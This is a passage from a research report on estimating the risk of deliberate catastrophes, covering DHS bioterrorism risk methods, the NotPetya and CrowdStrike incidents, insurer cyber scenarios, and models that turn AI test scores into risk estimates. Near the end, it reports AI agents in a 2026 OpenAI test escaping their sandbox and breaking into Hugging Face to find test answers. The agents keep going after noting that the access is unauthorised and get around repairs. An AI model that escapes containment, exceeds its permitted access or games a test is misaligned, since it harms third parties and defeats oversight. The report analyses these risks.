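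DHS adopted some of the advice. Its 2008 assessment added indirect economic losses and harm to agriculture and the environment, but still reported relative risk. Parnell and colleagues said none of the changes affected their judgement of the method. On its website, DHS promised to include all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates, and planned research on models of terrorists' decisions. In 2011, a former committee member still complained that the department promoted the old approach. Other parts of the government kept working on the problem. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes workshops in 2021 and 2022, one classified, on the models that a Pentagon agency uses to anticipate rare events.

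### Two entrances

A simple example shows why intent matters. Suppose a building has two entrances, and each fails by accident in 1% of years. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Making one entrance completely secure roughly halves the risk, to 1%.

Now suppose that there are no accidents, but one attacker a year tries whichever entrance is weaker. While the entrances are equally weak, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting through either one. Once the owner has secured one, the attacker uses the other and still has a 1% chance. Securing one entrance halved the accident risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk from an attacker who can switch to the other. Economists call this switching substitution.

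An event tree with fixed probabilities would not account for an attacker switching to the other entrance. Experts might reasonably have given each entrance a 50% chance of being the target. If nobody revised those figures after the owner secured one entrance, the calculated risk would fall from 1% to 0.5%, while the real risk stayed the same.

Defences can also work better against an attacker than against accidents. If the attacker notices the new lock and gives up, the risk falls from 1% to zero, even though the other entrance is as weak as ever. This is deterrence, and it has no equivalent in nature, since a storm does not leave a house alone because the neighbours have reinforced their roof. If some attackers give up and the rest switch entrances, then:

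risk after securing one entrance = share of attackers who persist × 1%

The same lock could therefore be worthless or completely effective, depending on the share of attackers who switch to another attack instead of giving up, which no accident record contains. The little evidence from terrorism suggests that both reactions occur. Among Binder's abandoned plots, the 12 that turned into plans for conventional attacks look like substitution, and the other 20 may include some that were deterred.

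Whether substitution matters depends on what the attacker switches to. Someone who gives up on a contagious disease and builds a bomb may still kill people but can no longer start an epidemic, so the switch reduces the risk of an epidemic as much as deterrence would. Switching to another contagious disease could leave that risk unchanged.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

DHS had asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to collect expert opinion on the committee's criticism. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, note that businesses and governments had used the method for more than 30 years, but that its use for terrorism was new and controversial. They made a fuller defence in 2010 with three colleagues, among them Steve Bennett, who had managed the department's assessment. They recommended expected consequences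 as a first indicator of terrorism risk, calculated as:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, and that in this respect the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from that of an earthquake. They also considered intelligence agencies one of the best sources on how terrorists think, despite the gaps in their knowledge.

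Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disagreed. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher, had served on the review committee. In their simplest example, an attacker has seen the experts' ranking of five possible attacks. If the attacker avoids the two ranked most likely, because the defender will be ready for them, the ranking becomes wrong because the attacker saw it. If the attacker instead treats the top of the list as a recommendation, the ranking is right only because the attacker followed it, and a random order would have been just as accurate. This matters less if the ranking is secret, as most of the 2006 assessment was, but attackers can often see which targets the government protects.

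Attackers can also wait for a better chance of success. Suppose that chance changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who acts as soon as it reaches 50% will wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who waits for 90% will take ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. The defences are the same, so the probability of success can't be estimated without specifying how patient the attacker is.

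Secrecy does not help if attackers can learn things for themselves. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan and cut its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget and cut both death tolls to 200,000. Experts would predict that the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender should apparently concentrate on B.

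But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B will work. B has a 60% chance of working. If it won't work, the attacker turns to A, which the defender has left unprotected. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's numbers. In its last column, the attacker can test both plans and prefers A if both would work.

| Defender's choice | Attacker cannot test either plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
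|---|---|---|---|
| No extra defence | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is best only if the attacker cannot test the plans. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out might prefer to split the budget, which reduces the worst result from 342,000 deaths to 144,000. Brown and Cox call this robust optimisation, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the attack probabilities that seem possible.

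One of their conclusions from this example is wrong, or at least badly worded. They describe the attacker who can test both plans as the lowest risk to the defender, because that attacker calls off the attack if neither plan would work. That attacker does make fewer attempts, but only by skipping attacks that would have failed. The chance of a successful attack is still 72%, the same as for an attacker who can test only B, and higher than the 60% for an attacker who can test nothing.

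Brown and Cox also show that a record of past attacks can mislead the defender. In their invented data, type A attacks succeeded four times as often as type B attacks, so protecting against type A seems sensible. But the attackers know that the record combines elite and ordinary members, and the defender does not.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
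| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups do about twice as well with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because elite members carried out most of those attacks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If new defences against type A push the elite towards type B, their success rate will go up. Real records of biological attacks could hide something similar, since they list amateurs alongside trained insiders such as Bruce Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters.

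Ezell responded that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already admitted. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) countered that he had not refuted any of their examples. They added that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts do not.

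Brown and Cox's examples count against using attack probabilities that leave out what the attacker might learn, or that stay fixed when the defences change. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model this learning. An expert who realised that the attacker could test plan B would put the chances at 60% for B and 40% for A, and the formula would then correctly recommend splitting the budget. Fixed probabilities are less of a problem for estimating how many people will die if policy stays the same, but they are a poor basis for choosing between defences, which was the purpose of the DHS assessment.

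### Models that nobody can test

Even a model that allows for an attacker's reasoning needs to be checked against events. In 2009 the Pentagon asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, how well the country could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks. OODA Loop says these attacks have a "sparse (or no) historical record" from which to build a model. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) concluded that nobody can validate a model of events that have not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon," as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *rare events* (2009).

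Some researchers had argued that the threat was too urgent for the usual scientific tests. According to Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns*, JASON rejected this and compared the problem to curing cancer or predicting earthquakes, where progress comes in small steps. JASON's scientists also urged defence officials to consider motivation when evaluating threats from weapons of mass destruction.

JASON did see a possible way forward if analysts assumed that rare events lie on a continuum with more common ones. They could then test a model on the common events and extend it to the rare ones. Clauset and Woodard relied on this assumption in their estimate for September 11. The assumption is reasonable for bombs but not for contagious diseases.

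JASON's warning applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Someone who decides that a biological attack is too unlikely to prepare for is also relying on a model that nobody has validated, even if that model is only an intuition. Analysts can still test some parts of a model separately, such as a simulation of how a disease spreads.

### Alternatives and their assumptions

The review committee proposed attacker-defender models, which calculate the attacker's choice. One version is a decision tree in which the attacker chooses actions to achieve a goal and chance determines everything else. In another, the defender first invests in defences, the attacker responds to the visible ones, and the defender then reacts using what those investments provided. The committee also suggested a game-theoretic model in which the consequences vary randomly.

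The two-entrance example is a very small attacker-defender model. It assumes that the attacker wants to get in, can tell which entrance is weaker, and comes once a year. Larger models need similar assumptions. DHS objected that the committee's versions would assume that terrorists always know which plan does the most damage, although even the US government cannot reliably predict this with its own simulations. A realistic model would need data on how much damage terrorists expect to do, and DHS pointed out that nobody has such data.

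The historical cases support this objection. Aum Shinrikyo evidently misjudged its own abilities, and the assumption that terrorists want to kill as many people as possible would have been wrong about the Rajneeshees, who wanted to win an election. An analyst can still use a model with a perfectly informed attacker to estimate roughly the most damage someone with given resources could do, but has to estimate the frequency of such attackers separately.

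Scenario analysis describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is, so it doesn't need frequencies. The National Academies cite advice to use it when little or nothing is known about an event's likelihood or impact, and give climate scientists' scenarios as an example. It can help a government find gaps in its preparations. But analysts have to assume they have included the scenarios that matter, and the method cannot by itself show how much to spend preparing for each.

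*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) shows how a lack of data can leave analysts with something close to scenario analysis. It starts from the standard combination of scenario, probability and consequence, divides a biological attack into six steps from intention to release, and compares an attacker who uses AI with one who does not at each step. The paper finds it reasonable to think that chatbots make some information easier to find, but nobody knew by how much, so a risk manager could not tell whether the increase was acceptable. It recommends stating assumptions about AI openly, or ranking concerns as low, medium or high. Such rankings are easier to defend than invented percentages, but they depend on experts meaning the same thing by "medium", and two risks with that label could differ tenfold.

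Ranges express uncertainty more precisely than single probabilities. Experts in the 2006 assessment gave a range for each probability, and DHS drew a family of exceedance curves from the results. In its draft, the committee recommended single probabilities instead, arguing that ranges complicated the calculation without changing the expected result. DHS replied that officials needed to see how uncertain the rankings were.

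The committee's argument holds only if the uncertainties at different steps are unrelated, which is unlikely for attackers. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all attackers are competent. Competent attackers pass each step 90% of the time, and the rest pass it 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But competent attackers complete both steps 81% of the time and the others 1%, so the true figure is 41%. With ten such steps, multiplying the averages gives 0.1%, but the true figure is 17%. The same error can affect any model that multiplies a chain of probabilities, including recent models of lone attackers.

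An analyst still has to judge where the ranges should end. This matters most in robust optimisation, because the worst case in the range determines the decision. If the range includes an attacker who could kill a large part of humanity, the method will favour defences against that attacker almost regardless of cost. It may allocate nothing to those defences if the analyst leaves that attacker out.

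## The NotPetya attack and the CrowdStrike outage compared

Analysts can compare deliberate and accidental failures of computer systems, but they cannot do the same for epidemics because they have no deliberate case. In 2017 the NotPetya attack disrupted companies around the world, and in 2024 a mistake by the security company CrowdStrike did the same. Both reached their victims through ordinary business software.

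### One attack and one mistake

NotPetya was malicious software that made computers unusable by scrambling their data. Its intended target was Ukraine. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used, and it then copied itself to other computers on the same networks. Some of those networks belonged to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine, so the software spread to computers around the world, as Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) describes. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, eight months after the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. DW quotes the White House as calling the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine.

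Estimates of the damage are rough. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), which also cites the security firm ESET's finding that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET's figure probably describes infected computers, which it can count much more easily than lost money. The White House said only that the damage was in the billions of dollars. The total usually quoted is $10 billion, a government estimate that Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, later confirmed to the magazine *Wired*.

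CrowdStrike sells software that protects companies' computers from attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a faulty update that made Windows machines crash. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, as Doan and Day (2024) report in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies lost $5.4 billion (cited in Allianz Commercial, 2026). Insurers were expected to pay only 10 to 20% of that loss. Parametrix's estimate leaves out smaller companies, most foreign ones and public services, so the full cost was higher.

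CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. A significant number were working again within days, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July.

The estimates cover different things, so they cannot show which event cost more. They do show that the CrowdStrike outage, an honest mistake, caused billions of dollars of damage, as did NotPetya, which the White House called the costliest cyberattack in history.

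### Why both were so large

CrowdStrike had nearly 30,000 customers, most of which installed its updates automatically, according to Nadeau (2024). Many of them ran critical services, so a failure on less than 1% of Windows machines could ground aircraft. The Ukrainian accounting program gave the NotPetya attackers similar reach. They did not have to break into each firm separately, because the firms had already agreed to run the supplier's updates.

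Suppose that 30,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. If the outages are independent, about 300 companies have one every year, and an insurer can plan for that. If all 30,000 depend on one supplier, and that supplier has a 1% chance of failing each year, about 99 years in 100 will pass without an outage, and in the other all 30,000 companies will stop on the same day. The average is 300 outages a year in both cases, but only the shared supplier can produce a catastrophe, as the wildfire did for the home insurer.

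In a smaller case in 2024, criminals broke into CDK Global, whose software runs car dealerships. The company shut down its own systems to contain the damage, and the shutdown disrupted every customer at once. Mastercard reports that about 15,000 dealerships lost service.

### What intent changed

An attacker can choose a day when the response is likely to be slow. NotPetya struck on 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian public holiday, when many offices were about to close, though this may have been a coincidence. CrowdStrike released its update on a Friday, presumably because it was ready rather than to slow the response.

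An attacker can also make the damage permanent. NotPetya looked like Petya, a strain of ransomware that Meyer (2018) dates to 2016 in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays, but NotPetya's victims could not get their data back by paying. They had to rebuild their machines and restore whatever they had saved elsewhere. CrowdStrike's update stopped computers from starting but left the data on them intact.

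The largest difference may be that attackers can study a repair and try something else, whereas the CrowdStrike problem could only shrink once the company had withdrawn its update. NotPetya itself shows little of this adaptation, because the software spread without further instructions once released. But American prosecutors have since blamed the same Russian military unit for both NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, so Ukraine was defending itself against a group that attacked repeatedly.

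The NotPetya attackers meant to do damage but did not control where it went. Russia had no obvious reason to close ports outside Ukraine, and much of the foreign damage was probably unintended, so in that respect the attack was partly an accident. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* argues that governments have shown considerable restraint because they fear a weapon spreading out of control, perhaps back to its owner. If so, the danger of spread makes such attacks more severe but less frequent.

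One attack and one accident are too few to estimate a base rate, but they support using accidents to estimate how severe an attack could be. The CrowdStrike outage shows how many machines one supplier can reach in a few hours. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could reach at least as many and do more lasting damage.

### Incidents since 2024

The August attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped its production for five weeks, appears to be the most expensive attack of 2025 with a published estimate. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 to 2.1 billion ($2.1 to 2.8 billion), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion*. Computer Weekly reports that more than 5,000 other organisations also lost money. Earlier that year, attacks on the retailers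 Marks & Spencer and the Co-op together cost £270 to 440 million.

An insurer's list of the ten main incidents of 2025 in Insurance Journal (2026) describes the Jaguar Land Rover attack as the most economically damaging to hit the UK. It still cost about half of what Parametrix estimated for CrowdStrike, and a quarter of the usual figure for NotPetya. The damage also spread differently. The 5,000 affected organisations lost business because they supplied or served a manufacturer that stopped building cars, not because they shared infected software.

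No attack or outage in 2026 has a published loss estimate that clearly exceeds these. This is weak evidence about the risk of extreme losses, because two years is a short time and estimates can take months. The Cyber Monitoring Centre needed four to six people working full time for more than a month to estimate the damage from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

### An insurer's catastrophe scenario

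Insurers have to decide how much money to hold for a cyber catastrophe far larger than any of these. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, complains that the debate over how severe such an event could be has lacked quantitative reference points. In his database of past losses, catastrophes caused by state actors total $40 billion over 26 years, or about $1.5 billion a year.

No event on record is as large as the ones insurers worry about, so they model hypothetical ones. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system (Lloyd's, 2023). The modellers estimated how much economic output 107 countries would lose over five years at three levels of severity, given each economy's exposure and resilience, and assigned each level a probability. The headline loss of $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted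 average of the three levels. In the table, the loss for the middle level and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Severity | Loss over five years | Probability | Lloyd's description | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years | $73 billion |
| Severe | About $9 trillion | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years | About $46 billion |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years | $19 billion |

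The expected loss is about $140 billion, but the period it covers is unclear. Lloyd's says the probabilities apply to the next five years, which would make the expected loss $28 billion a year. But the scenario with a 3.32% probability is described as a 1-in-30-year event, and a 3.32% chance over five years would mean about once in 150 years. The percentages match the descriptions only if they are chances per year, which would make the expected loss $140 billion a year.

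Even the lower figure is 18 times the yearly average in Johansmeyer's record of state attacks. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Lloyd's counts lost output across the whole world economy. The record also cannot rule the scenario out, because even if a 1-in-30-year event had been possible throughout those 26 years, there would have been a 41% chance of not seeing one. Treating the scenario as a finding would be equally wrong. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the scenario's creators did not consider it likely, and that the British government's own research had found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

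The three levels also imply a tail in which losses about seven times as large are some 33 times as rare. This corresponds to an exceedance exponent of about −1.8, steeper than the −1.4 for terrorist attacks and much steeper than any of the curves for all natural epidemics. But the modellers chose those probabilities from what Lloyd's calls "several risk factors". A different choice for the extreme level would give a different exponent, and the record could not show which was better because no event at any of the three levels has occurred.

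Scenarios like this are still useful for estimating who would lose what. The whole cyber insurance market took in just over $9 billion in premiums in the year before the Lloyd's scenario. Nearly all of a $3.5 trillion loss would fall on companies and governments without cover for it.

### The "cyber pandemic" comparison

People sometimes call an event on this scale a "cyber pandemic". NotPetya resembled an epidemic in that each infected computer could infect others, so the number of victims did not depend on how hard the attackers worked. Computers that ran the same vulnerable software were like a population without immunity. NotPetya spread far faster than any disease, since malicious software can cross a company's network in minutes.

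Every machine hit by the CrowdStrike outage got the fault directly from the supplier, and a crashed computer could not pass it on. A closer biological comparison than a pandemic would be contaminated food, as in the restaurant poisonings in Oregon. Anyone who calls both events cyber pandemics is using the phrase to mean that many organisations were hit at once, and should not expect epidemic curves to apply.

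Even contagious software differs from disease in how people can stop it. A software company can write a patch in days and deliver it to millions of machines overnight, while making enough COVID-19 vaccine took about two years. But a patch has to be installed to work. Three months before the attack, Microsoft had issued a patch for one of the weaknesses NotPetya used, and many companies had not installed it. Installing patches automatically would have helped them, but automatic installation also let CrowdStrike's mistake reach 8.5 million machines before anyone could stop it.

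Companies can also restore machines from backups. Maersk's chairman said that its staff reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days. Deaths cannot be reversed, which is the main reason not to apply a distribution of epidemic deaths to cyber attacks.

Cyber incidents do cause deaths, mostly by delaying medical care. Mastercard notes that attacks on hospitals can endanger patients when ambulances have to go elsewhere. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a long wait for a blood test, during a 2024 ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier, had contributed to a patient's death. A long failure of electricity or water could kill many more people, but no cyber attack has yet caused one on that scale.

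The comparison works better for money. Lloyd's also modelled a human pandemic, with a loss of $13.6 trillion, about four times the $3.5 trillion loss from the payments attack. Glennerster and colleagues value a life at $1.3 million. At that value, NotPetya's $10 billion is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, and the payments attack's loss to 2.7 million, roughly a year of deaths at the intensity of COVID-19. By this measure, a cyber attack could do as much harm as a pandemic, but of these two attacks only the hypothetical payments attack comes close.

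### From AI test scores to expected losses

Cybercrime is common, so analysts who want to know how AI changes the risk can start from an existing rate of attacks and ask what would raise it. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, have built a method for this. It begins with a formula for one type of attack, set out by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

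expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers estimate each factor without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass a given test. Because the factors multiply, an AI system that raised each of the four by half would make expected damage about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

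*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, shows how the middle step works. It looked only at whether a criminal group attacking a large company would succeed in creating and installing malicious software. Forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. Experts then saw five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises used to test AI systems. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI system could solve.

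The estimate was 30 to 35% for the AI systems of early 2025 and 40 to 65% for a system that could solve even the hardest puzzles. If nothing else changed, the higher range would multiply expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6.

Only seven experts completed the exercise, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The other five disagreed about what the puzzles measured. One group thought the hard ones closely resembled real attacks, so a system that solved them would help criminals a great deal. The other thought real attacks were much messier, and that few criminals would know how to use such a system well. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement, so the researchers recommend experiments that directly measure how much better people do with AI.

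*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving access) to state espionage. Experts estimated the chance of each step succeeding, assuming the attacker had completed the one before. This can avoid the error of multiplying average probabilities if the experts remember that attackers who get far are probably the competent ones.

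In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected damage. The decrease in the other two is partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Nine human experts worked on only one model, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, because each had to make dozens of estimates. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the part of five different experts, and it often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. When most of the expected damage comes from the high end of a range, cutting off that end lowers the average even if the typical case gets worse.

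Where the two could be compared, human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk than the artificial experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The results therefore depend heavily on who or what supplies the estimates, and the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The estimates without AI also have gaps, since attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often don't report attacks. But the estimates are based on crimes that happen every day. If the models are badly wrong about the next few years, recorded losses should eventually show it, whereas a model of deliberate epidemics can't be checked this way.

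### One campaign that people directed and one that nobody ordered

In the models, people use AI as a tool, and such cases now exist. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, so this was plainly deliberate misuse. AI reduced the human labour the attack took, which in the formula mostly means more attempts per attacker.

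The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, does not fit the formula as easily. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its own models, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They escaped the isolated system meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on this narrow goal. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible.

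There is a good case for calling this an accident. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An employee who investigated the intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also missed several warnings in the preceding weeks (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and missed warnings are common in industrial accidents. The damage was limited. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* uses the phrase "accidental cyberattack" and reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

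But the agents behaved much more like attackers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they shared discoveries, divided up the work and took actions "that no human directed". In some of the published reasoning, the agents noted that the intrusion was probably unauthorised, and they carried on. They also got around repairs, which a virus leaking through a laboratory drain would not try to do. OpenAI blocked one route and finished rebuilding the affected system on 8 July, and the agents regained access to the internet the same day.

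Under the definitions used for laboratories and terrorists, the intrusion was an accident, because no person intended the harm. It should be classed that way when estimating how often such intrusions will happen. Each test or other use of a capable agent is an opportunity for an accident, and AI companies can count these much as regulators can count laboratory-years. OpenAI's review also found a few cases in other tests in which models had used login details exposed on the internet, so a count of incidents should include lesser breaches as well as the one that made the news.

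Accident data are a poor guide to how well safeguards will work, however. A safeguard that stops 99% of random failures may stop a far smaller share of agents that keep searching for a way around it, and several safeguards may fail together if agents share what they learn. To estimate how well safeguards will work, an analyst needs to model an adaptive attacker, even though there was no attacker in the usual sense.

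## A 2025 model of epidemics caused by lone attackers

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores do not show how much more likely an epidemic has become. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the research organisation GovAI, tried to use test scores to estimate this increase for epidemics caused by lone attackers. Like SaferAI's researchers, he estimated the risk without AI and then how AI would change it. But he had no past epidemics of this kind to start from, so he divided the path to one into steps and looked for a separate reference class for each.

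### Six factors

The model multiplies six numbers:

expected annual deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

"People" means everyone with a given level of education and enough money. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus in good conditions if nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of that group who would also succeed in the real world, where the police or a supplier might stop them. The attempt rate is the share of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. The chance of an epidemic is the probability that a release kills more than 10,000 people within three years, and the last factor is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

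Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for biologists with a relevant doctorate, STEM graduates, and other people with enough money. His 90% intervals are in brackets, and the last two rows are calculated from his central values.

| | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
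| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| People who could succeed | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Chance of a release per year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

Across the three groups, the chance of a release adds up to 0.77% a year. He assumes that any release has a 20% chance (10–40%) of starting an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people (100,000 to 10 million). The chance of an epidemic is then 0.15% a year, or about one every 650 years, which matches his headline figure (interval 0.02 to 1.4%). Three quarters of the risk comes from the biologists, who make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model.

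Righetti's summary table labels operational success as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", the opposite of what his text describes. The text must be right, because if 65% of biologists and 26% of everyone else failed at this stage, about 230,000 people could succeed, but he reports 89,000. He also gives the success rate for graduates as 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. This hardly matters for the risk without AI, because most of that risk comes from biologists. Using 50% for both other groups would raise the chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.19% a year.

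### How many people could succeed

The number of people with the relevant skills and enough money is the factor with the best data. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti multiplied this by 16, rather than by the 45 years of a working life, because fewer people took such degrees in the past and old skills go out of date. He then multiplied by 0.6 for the share with enough money and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000 people, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing his estimates with private ones.

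Laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti gives the example of ten people who work on a weapon, eight of whom stop after one month while two continue for three. If one month gives a 10% chance of success and three months give 50%, an average of 1.8 people would succeed. If AI let everyone do three months' work in one, the average would rise to five, even if nobody became more persistent.

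To estimate persistence, he used records of past plots. Of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least 38% lasted six months and 23% lasted a year. Among 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives, the figures were 33% and 7%. As a check, he looked at gym members, online students, dieters and people who had made New Year's resolutions. In one clinical study, 44% of dieters were still taking part after six months. He settled on a simple rule that half of the people still trying give up each time the duration doubles. Under this rule, of those who try for one month, about 16% are still trying after six months and 8% after a year.

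Dieters are a weak check because they don't risk arrest or prison. The evidence from the plots is biased in both directions. Police ended many of them, which makes the plotters look less persistent than they were. But people who gave up after a few weeks rarely appear in any record, so the typical plotter was probably less persistent than the recorded ones. Righetti's rule gives lower figures than most of these sources, which is a sensible correction for the early quitters missing from the records.

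Righetti then combined persistence with estimates of laboratory success from a larger survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). This gave a chance of success of about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates. About 85% of the graduates' successes would come from the minority who keep trying for at least six months. AI would have to produce results within three to six months to help most novices, because few would continue for longer. A separate panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 55 to 75% for highly skilled people and 0 to 5% for novices. Righetti chose 20% for biologists and 1% for graduates.

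Another check used a study of 9,830 operations, in which about 3% had complications caused by medical error. If a procedure has 14 difficult steps and a 3% chance of error at each, it will succeed 65% of the time (0.97¹⁴). Similar calculations with student laboratory exercises, glider accidents and industrial error rates put non-experts' chance of success anywhere from practically zero to an upper limit of 85%. Almost any estimate would fall within that range, so the check does not support 1% over 0.1% or 10%. Righetti knew of no public experiment that had measured how novices perform in a laboratory. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed.

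Righetti took an upper limit for operational success from 23 sophisticated robberies, of which 18 succeeded (78%), and a lower limit from 32 plots to kill American presidents since World War II, only two of which injured the target (6%). Both samples are flawed, because people tend to write about the robberies that worked and hardly anyone is as well guarded as a president. The closest comparison is with the 48 individuals in the University of Maryland's database who tried to get a biological agent, ten of whom (21%) succeeded. But some of those agents were toxins, and obtaining an agent is only part of an attack. Righetti started from about 20% for novices in general and adjusted it upwards, because someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable than most.

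### How many would try

The attempt rate has the weakest evidence of the six factors and the widest intervals. The risk of killing people on their own side may deter terrorists from starting an epidemic. Righetti notes that a lone attacker may care less about this, having fewer allies to protect. To quantify such motives, he compared several kinds of violence and plotting. The table converts his estimates to a common unit.

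| Reference class | Events per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Murder-suicide attempts by airline pilots, per million pilots | 0.3 |
| Plots to kill a US president (figure in the main text) | 0.1 |
| Public mass shootings in the United States | 0.015 |
| Graduates who sought a biological agent other than a toxin | 0.01 |
| Plots to kill a US president (figure in the appendix) | 0.0025 |
| Groups that might have used a contagious disease if they could | 0.002 |
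| Violence by people whose beliefs could justify an epidemic | 0.0005 |

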